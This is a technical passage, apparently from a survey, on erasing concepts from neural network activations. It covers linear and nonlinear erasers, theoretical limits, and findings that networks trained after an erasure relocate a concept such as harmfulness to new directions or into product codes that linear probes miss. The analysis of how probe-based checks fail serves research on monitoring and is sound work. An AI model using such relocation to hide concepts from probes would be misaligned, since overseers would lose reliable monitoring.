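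LEACE achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change of any eraser that applies one matrix and adds one constant vector. For a concept with k classes, it removes at most k − 1 dimensions. With 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left linear probes above chance. On the biographies, LEACE reduced linear recovery of gender to chance, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

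### What linear erasure can miss

A small example shows how much of a concept can survive linear erasure. Let $z$ be the concept's label (not a probe's score), equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Let $a$ be an independent feature with the same distribution, and let the activation be $(z,\ za,\ a)$. The average activation is $(1,0,0)$ when $z=+1$ and $(-1,0,0)$ when $z=-1$. The three coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one, so whitening changes nothing, and LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero.

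| $z$ | $a$ | Before erasure | After erasure | Product of the last two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+1, +1, +1) | (0, +1, +1) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (+1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, −1, +1) | (0, −1, +1) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, +1, −1) | (0, +1, −1) | −1 |

Both class averages are now zero, so the theorem applies. A linear probe fitted by cross-entropy gets zero weights and a loss of one bit, which is chance level. Any other weights give an AUROC of exactly 0.5. But the product of the remaining coordinates is $za\cdot a = za^2 = z$, so a probe that multiplies them is always right. LEACE has destroyed no information, since the four cases still have four different activations.

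The classes differ in how the last two coordinates vary together. Each coordinate alone is $+1$ half the time in both classes, so the averages and variances match. Their covariance within a class is $\mathbb{E}[za\cdot a\mid z]=z$, which gives the covariance matrices

$$\Sigma_{z=+1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{z=-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

When $z=+1$ the two coordinates always agree, and when $z=-1$ they always disagree.

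The theorem does not cover accuracy at a cutoff, because that is not a convex loss. A linear probe that predicts "$z=+1$" only when $za+a$ is greater than 1 is right in three of the four cases. A representation can therefore be guarded in LEACE's sense and still allow a linear probe to reach 75% accuracy, although no ordinary fitting procedure with a convex loss would select that probe over a constant.

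The example also shows that a concept can be guarded over a whole dataset but not within parts of it. Among activations with $a=+1$, the second coordinate equals $z$, so a linear probe fitted on those alone recovers $z$ perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender in the biographies may likewise be unreadable over the whole set but readable among nurses. To counter this, they fitted each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tested several erasers with separate probes for each class of the main task, and found that low linear recovery overall does not in general imply low recovery within the classes.

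*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to probes that compute polynomials. A polynomial of degree $N$ cannot beat a constant guess if the classes have the same moments up to order $N$, which are the averages of all products of up to $N$ coordinates. Linear probes are the case $N=1$. For $N=2$, the covariances must match too, so erasing covariance differences as well would stop a probe from using the product $za\cdot a$.

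Their quadratic eraser, QLEACE, makes averages and covariances equal across classes, but it has to transform each class differently, which can add information about the label. Pixel values, for example, fill a box, and QLEACE distorts that box into a different shape for each class. When Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on data erased this way, two modern architectures learned slowly for about 16 passes through the data. Their loss then dropped sharply and ended lower than on the original images. A variant with one transformation for all classes avoids this "backfiring" but leaves some covariance differences.

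### Erasers built against nonlinear probes

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much of a concept linear erasers leave behind in 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. At each model's middle layer, they erased one of three concepts (sycophancy, the gender of a biography's subject or the safety of a response), for 39 settings in total. They then trained a new nonlinear probe and compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common class. After LEACE, the probe was more accurate by over 18 percentage points on average. Linear erasure was enough to remove sycophancy, but gender, which correlates with profession, was much harder.

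Several newer erasers target nonlinear probes. The obvious method is to fit a nonlinear probe, move the activations until it fails, and repeat. *Shielded Representations* (2023) does this by moving each activation to the probe's decision boundary. But each round defeats only one probe, so other methods try to match the classes' whole distributions so that no probe can distinguish the classes.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) does this with an orthogonal projection, using a method called LEOPARD. Its training objective compares the similarity of activations within a class to their similarity across classes, where similarity falls off with distance. The resulting measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero only if the two classes have the same distribution of activations. In the example above, deleting both $z$ and $za$ would achieve this, leaving only $a$.

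Keeping fewer dimensions in LEOPARD erases more of the concept but also removes more of the other information. On BERT's representations of the biographies, a nonlinear probe recovered gender with 99.4% accuracy before erasure, against 53.5% for guessing. When LEOPARD was applied after LEACE and kept 150 dimensions, this fell to 55.9%, but accuracy on professions also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy by less than two more points and profession accuracy by another eleven. LEOPARD assumes that some set of directions contains everything about the concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that this assumption hurt performance for race in tweets, where an older nonlinear eraser brought recovery of race closer to chance and preserved more of the sentiment.

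In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) replace the projection with a series of small trained networks, a method they call Obliviator. The training objective sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activation and smooth functions of the label. This sum, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is zero only if activation and label are independent, provided the family of functions is rich enough. The networks lower it in small steps while preserving other information. Akbari and colleagues then tested various nonlinear probes and reported the accuracy of the best one. Across three datasets and two experimental set-ups, that accuracy was 8 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier methods and at chance after Obliviator.

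The loss in profession accuracy from erasing gender varied by model. Accuracy fell noticeably with BERT and GPT-2, but only mildly with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model when the eraser had access to the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss partly reflects which features a particular model has entangled, and need not reflect a link between gender and profession in the world.

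Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from its input, so an experimenter cannot simply put it back into the network. Their own eraser, MANCE, keeps the number of dimensions the same. It fits a nonlinear probe and computes, for each activation, the direction that would most change the probe's prediction. It then moves the activation along only the part of that direction in which nearby, unedited activations also vary, by no more than a fixed fraction of the distance to those neighbours. It fits a new probe after every eight rounds. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes two directions in which the class covariances differ most.

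To compare erasers fairly, Avitan and colleagues set a limit on how much accuracy each could lose on a second concept, such as profession when the target was gender. Results for two of the limits were:

| Eraser | Excess over chance, loss of at most 1 point | Excess over chance, loss of at most 5 points | Settings at chance, loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
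| INLP | 14.1 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| LEACE, then two covariance directions | 9.6 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The averages include only settings where the eraser stayed within the limit. MANCE++ stayed within the stricter limit in 33 of 39 settings. The figures for Obliviator are less certain than they look, because another table in *MANCE* shows it within the limit in only 13 settings.

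Deleting the two covariance directions roughly halves what LEACE leaves behind, so much of the remainder in real language models seems to resemble the product in the worked example, a difference in covariance without a difference in averages. Removing the rest requires a stronger method.

A score of 0.0 for MANCE++ means that one kind of probe, a small network with 128 hidden units, failed on average. MANCE fits networks of this general type while it erases, so the test favours it. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not a guarantee. Results on the GloVe vectors after INLP support this caution, since one nonlinear classifier scored 85% and another scored at chance.

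### The limits of perfect erasure

Could an eraser defeat every probe and still preserve everything else? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves a trade-off. Suppose an erased activation retains $u$ bits of information about the original activation $h$. Then its information about the concept $c$ is at least

$$u - H(h\mid c),$$

where $H(h\mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the activation for someone who already knows the concept. Below $H(h\mid c)$ bits, erasure can be perfect. Above it, every further bit retained reveals at least one more bit about the concept. The activation $(z,\ za,\ a)$ contains two bits, of which $z$ accounts for one. An eraser that keeps only $a$ retains one bit and reveals nothing, which is the best possible. LEACE keeps both bits and so reveals $z$ completely.

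The pairing described in the last section reaches the ceiling of $H(h\mid c)$ bits when every activation of one class has an equally common partner in the other. Perfect erasure does not always reach this ceiling.

Two equally likely classes may have no such pairing. For example, suppose the harmful class has two texts with probability ½ each, and the harmless class has two with probabilities ¾ and ¼. The ceiling is then 0.91 bits. An eraser can send one harmful text to output A and the other to output B. It then sends the common harmless text to A two-thirds of the time and to B otherwise, and always sends the rare one to B. Each output now has probability ½ in both classes, so erasure is perfect, but the random assignment loses information, leaving only about 0.66 bits. The paper uses this kind of random assignment for unequal classes, but relies on approximations because finding the best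 assignment is computationally hard.

Pairing activations from different classes also requires knowing which class each one belongs to. An eraser that reaches the ceiling must therefore contain a perfect detector of the concept. *LEACE* similarly suggests in a footnote that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. It adds that, in the worst case, activations could contain the concept in an encrypted form that no practical probe or eraser could decode. The paper conjectures that protecting a concept from nonlinear probes in general, without destroying other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

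In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) supply such knowledge by assuming that a fixed function produces each activation from the concept and a second, independent factor containing everything else, and that no two combinations produce the same activation. Their eraser has an encoder that computes the erased version and a decoder that reconstructs the original from the erased version and the concept's label. They prove that if the reconstruction is exact and the erased version is independent of the concept, erasure is perfect and no other information is lost. In the worked example, the encoder would output $a$, and the decoder would use $a$ and $z$ to rebuild $(z,\ za,\ a)$.

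Training only approximates these two conditions. In experiments on the biographies, the method preserved more accuracy on professions than Obliviator at the same level of gender recovery. But the proof does not cover cases where the concept is statistically related to the information to be preserved, as gender is to profession. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that full erasure and full preservation cannot both be achieved in such cases, though in a simulation small departures from independence did only a little harm.

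### Do networks need more than linear erasure?

A defender of linear erasure can reply that what the network uses matters more than what a probe could recover. *LEACE* argues that nonlinear erasers may be unnecessary because interpretability research has usefully described networks as encoding features in linear subspaces. If the later layers detect harmfulness along a direction, deleting it there would in practice stop the network from using the concept, even if a probe with new weights could still recover it from a product.

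*LEACE* offers some support for this with an experiment that linearly erased part-of-speech information at the input to every layer. The erasers were fitted from the first layer to the last, so that each accounted for the ones before it. In LLaMA 7B, the loss at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently depends on the linear form. But it may also use whatever nonlinear form remained. Testing this would require erasing that form too and checking whether the loss rises further.

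The defence also assumes that the layers above the eraser cannot already turn the remainder back into a linear form. In the worked example, that takes very little computation:

$$z = \tfrac12\big(|za+a| - |za-a|\big).$$

Since $|u| = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, a layer with four ReLU units can compute it. Whether a given network has such units depends on what it learned before erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced this risk by applying INLP just before the network's final linear layer and refitting only that layer, so no nonlinear step came between the eraser and the weighted sums that determined the output.

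Finally, the defence assumes the network is frozen. Its layers learned to use a linear feature because one was available, and they cannot learn to use anything else unless training continues. In the LEACE run on Waterbirds by Fel and colleagues, the network kept training, and the covariances of the two classes still pointed in different directions.

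## Relocation to a new direction

If a network keeps training after an eraser has deleted a concept's direction, it can start to encode the concept in the remaining directions, and the new encoding can be linear. Fel and colleagues derive this process in a network with two linear layers, then look for it in larger networks.

### The gradient under a projection

An encoder, here a matrix $W$, turns an input $x$ with features $x_1, x_2, \dots$ into an activation $h = Wx$. One of the features is the unwanted concept. A projection $P = I - AA^\top$ deletes the directions in the columns of $A$, which are the ones that encode the concept at the moment of deletion. A head with weights $w$ then makes the prediction

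$$\hat y = w^\top P W x.$$

Training continues on $W$ and $w$, while $P$ stays fixed.

An infinitely weighted penalty on the activation's component along a direction forces that component to zero, as a projection does. An infinitely weighted penalty on the head's sensitivity to the direction leaves the component in place but prevents it from affecting the head's output. If the head is linear, both penalties have the same effect on training as the projection. Penalties with a finite weight restrict the network less.

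Let $\delta = \hat y - y$ be the error on one example, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. By the chain rule, gradient descent moves the parameters along

$$-\nabla_W L = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]^\top, \qquad -\nabla_w L = -PW\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x].$$

Both updates lie entirely in the space that $P$ keeps, so nothing changes along the deleted directions. The old encoding of the concept therefore remains in $h$ at full strength, where a probe could still detect it, but it no longer reaches the head.

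The update also creates a new encoding. Column $j$ of $W$ determines how feature $x_j$ enters the activation, and it moves along

$$-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x_j].$$

The head reads the wanted features using $Pw$, the part of its weights that remains after the projection. The concept therefore reappears along a direction that the head already reads.

The concept starts to regrow at full speed right after it is deleted. Suppose the features have mean zero and variance one, the concept is independent of the others, and the model had fitted the target as well as a linear model can. Just after an exact deletion, $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_j] = -\beta_j$, where $\beta_j$ is the concept's coefficient in the best linear prediction. A first step of size $\eta$ then restores $\eta\,\|Pw\|^2\beta_j$ of that coefficient. Neither $Pw$ nor $\beta_j$ depends on how much of the concept is still encoded, so the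 concept can regrow even after an exact deletion. It could not if the encoding grew in proportion to its own size. If the projection misses part of the concept, regrowth starts from a higher level but at almost the same speed.

The derivation assumes that the concept starts with its own direction. A two-layer linear network trained from small random weights would instead put everything it uses into one direction, and deleting that direction would also delete the wanted features. Fel and colleagues therefore start with an encoder that gives each feature a separate direction, as a stand-in for a pretrained network.

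### A worked example

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, with mean zero and variance one, and let the target be $y = x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The concept is $x_2$. The encoder is the identity matrix, so the activation is $(x_1, x_2)$. A head with weights $(1, 0.5)$ fits the target exactly.

Now the projection deletes the second coordinate. The prediction becomes $x_1$, the error is $-0.5x_2$, and $\mathbb{E}[\delta x] = (0, -0.5)$. With $Pw = (1, 0)$, the encoder moves along

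$$-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The head's weights do not change on this first step, because the error is uncorrelated with the only coordinate the head receives. After a step of size 0.1, that coordinate is $x_1 + 0.05x_2$, and the model has recovered a tenth of its former weight on the concept. The encoder's second row is still $(0, 1)$.

| | Surviving coordinate | Head's weight on it | Loss | Correlation with $x_2$ |
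|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after deletion | $x_1$ | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| After one step | $x_1 + 0.05x_2$ | 1 | 0.101 | 0.05 |
| At convergence | $0.95x_1 + 0.47x_2$ | 1.06 | 0 | 0.45 |

The loss can return to zero only if the surviving coordinate is proportional to $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, whose correlation with $x_2$ is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.45$. The exact coefficients in the last row assume very small steps.

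Suppose $x_2$ is a label of $+1$ or $-1$ and $x_1$ is normally distributed. The original probe, which reads only the second coordinate, gets a constant from the projected activation, so its AUROC is 0.5. A fresh probe on the first coordinate also starts at 0.5 but reaches 0.76 at convergence, so the concept has moved to a direction that the original probe does not read.

### What drives the regrowth

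The concept regrows only if the task error correlates with it, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[\delta x_j]$ is nonzero. If the target had been $x_1$ alone, the head would have given $x_2$ no weight, so deleting $x_2$ would have caused no error and the encoder would not have changed. The task loss therefore does not restore a concept that does not help with the task. In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment, however, a comment's toxicity presumably helps to predict its next words, so the language-modelling loss continues to train the model to represent it.

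A useless concept can still regrow temporarily if the projection also removes a useful feature that correlates with it, because the error then correlates with both. In the linear model, training later removes the concept's weight as the useful feature recovers.

Correlated features can also slow the return of a useful concept. If the wanted features partly predict the concept, the model can reduce its error by rebuilding the concept or by giving more weight to the features that predict it. It does both at first, then later shifts the weight back to the concept. Fel and colleagues solve a simplified version of these dynamics and find the moment when the substitute features carry the most weight. At a correlation of 0.95, the model has by then closed 98% of the gap in its loss but regained only 53% of its reliance on the concept. With no correlation, it would have regained 86% by the time it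 closed that much of the gap. A short fine-tuning run could therefore keep some of the benefit of a fixed projection, but training to convergence would lose all of it.

### Every earlier block receives the signal

Most modern networks are residual, meaning that each block adds its output to the activation it receives. Let $h_i$ be the activation after block $i$, and suppose the projection comes after block $j$. If $F$ is the rest of the network above the projection, then the training signal that reaches block $i$ is

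$$\delta\left(\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_i}\right)^{\!\top} P\,\nabla F, \qquad \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_i} = \prod_{k=i+1}^{j}\left(I + \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right),$$

where $f_k$ is the output of block $k$. Multiplying out the product gives the identity matrix plus other terms. The identity carries the signal $\delta P\nabla F$ unchanged to every block below the projection, so each block whose inputs contain the concept is pushed to rebuild it along directions that the layers above already read.

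The old encoding is also less fixed than in the two-layer model. Training preserves the component along the deleted directions only in the output matrix of the last block before the projection. Earlier blocks can change what they write along those directions, and blocks after the projection can write to them again. Keeping the directions empty would require a projection after every later block.

An older experiment on language models fits this account, although it removed neurons instead of directions. Lo, Barez and Cohen (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned neurons that represented a concept and retrained the models to recognise named entities. Performance recovered quickly. Advanced concepts moved to earlier layers, and pruned concepts moved to neurons that already responded to similar meanings.

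Fel and colleagues tested the prediction in a small residual network with six wanted features, one unwanted concept, and one block on each side of the projection. They trained it for 10,000 steps, deleted the concept's direction, and trained it for 6,000 more. Within 100 steps of resuming training, a fresh linear probe could predict the concept perfectly from the projected activations in all five runs. The network's accuracy returned to 79%, the best possible on this task, whereas without the concept it could have reached at most 61%.

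### A fixed direction in Waterbirds

Fel and colleagues also tested relocation in DINOv2, using the background of Waterbirds images as the concept. In the standard dataset, the background matches the bird in 95% of training images, according to *Agree to Disagree* (2022). In the version Fel and colleagues built, it matches for all 2,066 training birds. Their test set showed 256 other birds on both backgrounds.

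To find the background direction, they pasted 64 birds onto both land and water and took the difference between the means of the two sets of images. Because the same birds appear in both sets, the difference reflects only the background. They then trained the whole encoder and a small classifier on top of it, penalizing the classifier's reliance on this direction.

Without a penalty, the background direction barely moved during training, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background stayed near chance. With a penalty on the initial direction throughout training, this accuracy rose, but the background direction moved away from the initial one. The classifier had learned not to use the penalised direction, while the encoder represented the background in another direction, where the penalty had no effect.

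A control with a frozen encoder, where the background direction cannot move, supports this explanation. In that control, penalising the initial direction was enough to achieve worst-group accuracy above 94%. With a trainable encoder, the remedy is to recompute the difference of means periodically and penalise the new direction. Fel and colleagues did this every 100 steps in their main experiments, including the runs with last-layer penalties described earlier.

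To see how often the direction needs refreshing, they compared periods of 50, 500 and 5,000 steps, with ten runs each. In these runs, the penalty multiplied the classifier's sensitivity to the background direction by the activation's component along it. The classifier's use of the current direction dropped sharply after each refresh. With the longer periods, this use could grow back before the next refresh, and worst-group accuracy had larger temporary drops after refreshes. With a period of 50 steps, accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there.

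A refresh has to come before much of the concept has regrown, so the right period depends on how fast the concept regrows. In the linear model, that speed is proportional to the learning rate and to the correlation between the task error and the concept. Each refresh blocks the concept again, which brings back some of the error that drives regrowth. In Waterbirds, the classifier can also reduce this error by learning to recognise the birds, which leaves less error for the background to reduce. Very frequent refreshes risk moving the concept into a nonlinear form.

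The refresh experiment does not completely isolate relocation, because its penalty can also fall if the encoder represents the background more weakly, and the length of the difference of means dropped after each refresh. Relocation explains the regrowth between refreshes better than it explains the drops.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) offers separate evidence that training on the task makes an encoder represent the background again. The paper describes a vision encoder trained to represent a bird the same way on any background. A linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder did well on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy fell sharply when training on the confounded images continued with the encoder unfrozen. No penalty blocked any direction at that stage, so the encoder may have returned to its old encoding of the background instead of finding a new one.

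### Entanglement with wanted features

A developer could easily find a rebuilt linear encoding with a fresh probe and erase it again. The second erasure can do more damage than the first, because the concept now shares a direction with features the model needs. In the linear model, they share a direction because the gradient moves every column of the encoder along the same vector $Pw$. Fel and colleagues call the result entanglement.

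In the worked example, removing the concept again also removes some or all of the wanted feature. At convergence, the full activation is $(0.95x_1 + 0.47x_2,\ x_2)$, and the concept's direction has turned from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.47, 1)$. If the developer replaces the old projection with one that deletes the new direction, the prediction becomes $0.63x_1$. This removes the concept, but also more than a third of the model's weight on the wanted feature. The loss is 0.19, compared with 0.125 after the first deletion. If the developer instead keeps the old projection and adds a second one to remove the concept from what is left, the second projection deletes the only remaining coordinate. The prediction is then always zero, and the loss is 0.625.

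The small residual network behaved similarly. During the first 1,000 steps after the original erasure, erasing the concept again reduced accuracy to between 42% and 56%, compared with the 61% possible without the concept. The damage shrank as training continued, because the head kept changing and the two kinds of feature slowly moved apart. Over the last 2,000 steps, accuracy after a new erasure was 57% to 60%. Erasing again therefore does the most damage soon after the concept has regrown.

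In Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues measured entanglement as the cosine similarity between the background direction and the direction that separates landbirds from waterbirds. They applied LEACE at the last layer, refitted it at every step and measured the cosine just before the eraser. It rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50, an older vision network. The original background direction's cosine with the bird direction stayed below 0.14 in both networks, so the increase came from the newly grown part of the background direction. As the overlap grows, each refit also deletes more of what distinguishes the birds. In an experiment on sycophancy in a language model, the corresponding cosines stayed below 0.1, so entanglement is not inevitable.

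### Rotation without failure, and failure without rotation

The angle through which a concept's difference of means has turned is an unreliable measure of relocation. The original probe can still work after a large rotation, and it can fail without any, because a probe's weights, unlike the difference of means, also depend on what else varies in the activations. Fel and colleagues call the difference of means a "pattern" and the probe's weights a "filter", terms they borrow from neuroimaging.

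The activation $(c+n,\ n)$ from the first section, with probe weights $(1, -1)$, can illustrate both cases. Let the unrelated quantity $n$ be normally distributed with standard deviation 5.

| | Activation | Difference of means | Original probe's score | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $(c+n,\ n)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $c$ | 1.0 |
| Rotation without failure | $(n,\ n-c)$ | $(0, -2)$ | $c$ | 1.0 |
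| Failure without rotation | $(c+n,\ -n)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $c+2n$ | 0.56 |

In the second row, the concept's direction has turned by 90 degrees, but the old probe is still perfect. In the third, the concept's direction is unchanged and only the unrelated quantity has changed, so the old probe now doubles that quantity instead of cancelling it. A new probe with weights $(1, 1)$ would again recover $c$ exactly.

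In practice, a concept's direction can also rotate without the original probe failing. In one harmfulness experiment on Mistral, the difference of means rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84, compared with 0.87 on a model trained without a harmfulness penalty.

The same distinction matters when choosing which direction to block. In the small residual network, Fel and colleagues also deleted the direction of a least-squares probe for the concept. This direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 to 0.52 with the direction along which activations changed with the concept. After the deletion, a fresh linear probe could still read the concept perfectly, and the network's accuracy was unchanged at 79%. The deletion therefore created no new error for training to correct by re-encoding the concept. On a frozen DINOv2, penalising the direction of a logistic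 probe gave a worst-group accuracy of about 80%, compared with about 90% when penalising the difference-of-means direction.

A fresh probe may succeed after the training probe's direction is blocked even if training did not move the concept. To attribute its success to training, an experimenter has to apply the same block to the starting model and check whether a fresh probe already succeeds there.

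## Relocation into a code that linear probes cannot read

A developer who finds that a concept has moved to a new direction can delete that direction too, and refit the deletion each time training moves the concept again. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small residual network like the one in the last section. When they refit the deletion rarely, the network rebuilt a linear encoding every time, but when they refit it often, the network came to rely on a product code, in which the concept appears only multiplied by wanted features. A linear probe cannot read such a code, and a linear eraser does not remove it.

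### Rare and frequent refits

The network has a block of ReLU units below the deletion, another above it, and a linear head on top. Each refit deletes the direction along which the activation currently covaries with the concept. Immediately afterwards, the covariance between activation and concept is zero, the condition *LEACE* enforces, so a linear probe cannot detect the concept.

The concept here is a number, not a yes-or-no label, so the experiment grades probes by $R^2$ instead of AUROC. If $b$ is the concept's value and $\hat b$ the probe's prediction,

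$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(b-\hat b)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}.$$

A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. A score of 0.9 means the squared errors are a tenth as large as those from predicting the average.

Fel and colleagues varied the time between refits, using a single random seed. When refits were at least 20 steps apart, a linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.93 while the current deletion was in place. The network also depended on this linear encoding, and its accuracy fell to about 0.50, or chance, when a new deletion removed it. The network could have reached 0.652 without the concept, but the rebuilt direction also carried wanted features, which the deletion removed too.

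When the linear probe was refit every 10 steps or fewer, its $R^2$ never exceeded 0.014, the most reassuring linear result of any schedule. But the model still used the concept almost as well as it could, with an accuracy of 0.80 just after a new deletion, compared with a best possible accuracy of 0.806 with full use of the concept. A nonlinear probe recovered the concept with an $R^2$ of 0.99, and the part of the activation that varied nonlinearly with the concept had grown from 0.04 to about 0.29 of the activation's typical size.

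The boundary between 10 and 20 steps is not firm, since the same refit period can end in either encoding depending on details of the set-up. In a separate set of five runs, all with refits every 20 steps, the network first rebuilt the concept linearly, and the linear probe's $R^2$ just before each refit averaged 0.89 to 0.98 through step 500. The network then switched to the product code. By step 800, accuracy after a new deletion was within 0.01 of the best possible in every run. The linear probe's $R^2$ had fallen to between 0.12 and 0.27, while a nonlinear probe's reached 0.95 to 0.96.

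### Why the linear route wins when it has time

A linear encoding starts to regrow at full speed right after a deletion. A product code grows slowly at first because the lower block has to write it and the upper block has to decode it, and improving either the writing or the decoding barely lowers the loss while the other is weak. But a refit deletes only the linear encoding, so with frequent refits it keeps starting over while the product code accumulates.

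Once the network can use the concept again through one encoding, the task error no longer correlates with the concept, so training puts little pressure on the other encoding to grow. This would explain why the linear probe's score fell in the five runs after the code took over. In runs without refits, the linear encoding returned instead, and the code shrank from 0.08–0.10 of the activation's size to 0.05–0.06.

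Networks learn from ordinary data in a similar order. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that image classifiers first use simple statistics, such as averages and covariances, and only later use more complex ones. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) adds evidence from language models. The cause is uncertain. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that these happen to be simple in our data. That explanation doesn't apply to the small residual network, where the gradients account for the order directly.

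Quirke and Belrose used LEACE to give every class of images the same average, then trained networks on the edited images. For every architecture and dataset they tried, the networks learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, but they still learned to classify the images from the information that remained.

### The product inside a ReLU unit

The ingredients of a product code are present in a single ReLU unit. Let the unit add a wanted feature $a$ to the concept $b$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\tfrac12(u+|u|)$, its output is half of $a+b+|a+b|$. The last term splits into two:

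$$|a+b| = \underbrace{\tfrac12\big(|a+b|+|a-b|\big)}_{\max(|a|,|b|)} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\big(|a+b|-|a-b|\big)}_{m}.$$

Replacing $b$ with $-b$ swaps $|a+b|$ and $|a-b|$. That leaves the first part unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. The unit's output is therefore

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)=\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12 b+\tfrac12\max(|a|,|b|)+\tfrac12 m, \qquad m=\frac{ab}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.$$

The formula for $m$ holds when $a\ge b>0$, because $|a+b|-|a-b|=2b$ gives $m=b$, and $ab/a$ is also $b$. If $b$ is larger, the same steps give $a$ for both. Changing the sign of either number changes the signs of both $m$ and $ab$, so the formula also holds for negative numbers. So $m$ has the sign of the product $ab$, but only the magnitude of whichever factor is smaller in absolute value.

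| $a$ | $b$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ | $\tfrac12 a$ | $\tfrac12 b$ | $\tfrac12\max$ | $\tfrac12 m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the columns for $\tfrac12 b$ and $\tfrac12 m$ change when $b$ changes sign. Linear erasure removes $\tfrac12 b$ from the layer's output. It leaves $\tfrac12 m$ because that term is uncorrelated with $b$, averaging zero over the two rows with $b=1$ and over the two with $b=-1$.

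A later layer can recover $b$ from $m$ if it also has $a$, by applying the same operation again:

$$\tfrac12\big(|m+a|-|m-a|\big)=\mathrm{sign}(b)\,\min(|a|,|b|).$$

In the third row, $m=-1$ and $a=-2$, so the result is $\tfrac12(3-1)=1$, the correct value of $b$. The result is exact whenever $|b|\le|a|$ and has the right sign otherwise. Four ReLU units are enough, as they were for recovering $z$ from $za$ and $a$ after LEACE. Smooth activation functions can also form products. If a function is roughly quadratic near zero, the difference between its values at $a+b$ and $a-b$ contains $(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2=4ab$, and two more units cancel the linear terms.

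A whole layer combines many such units with different weights, which smooths out the sharp maximum. In the five runs with refits, the code was close to the concept times a weighted sum of the wanted features, divided by the length of the input vector. This form explained 92–94% of the code's variance.

The code had to involve the wanted features. The network has no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles every activation. Any part of the activation that depended on $b$ alone and reversed its sign with $b$ would therefore be a constant times $b$, which is a linear encoding that the deletion removes. A part that depended on $b$ alone but stayed the same when $b$ changed sign could encode only the size of $b$, and the task requires the sign.

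### The code exists before training strengthens it

This algebra does not depend on what the network has learned, so any ReLU layer that mixes the concept with other features will normally contain products of the concept and those features. Fel and colleagues confirmed this in untrained copies of the network. After they deleted the covariance direction, a linear probe recovered nothing, but a nonlinear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.95. In the trained network, a nonlinear probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 right after the first deletion.

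After 6,000 more steps with refits, the nonlinear probe scored 0.95 to 0.96, so training had barely changed how well it could read the concept. However, the network now used the code more. Accuracy just after a new deletion rose from roughly 0.61, the level achievable without the concept, to 0.79, and the code grew from 0.08–0.09 to 0.27–0.29 of the activation's size.

"Relocation" is an imprecise word here because the network already contained a faint nonlinear copy of the concept before training. Training strengthened that copy, and the upper block learned to decode it. An experimenter who ran a nonlinear probe only after training would see a score near 1 and might credit it to training, although an untrained network would have scored nearly as high.

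### A linear readout cannot use the code

A linear head outputs a weighted sum $w^\top h$ of the activation. After the deletion, $\mathrm{Cov}(h,b)=0$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w^\top h,\ b)=w^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,b)=0$$

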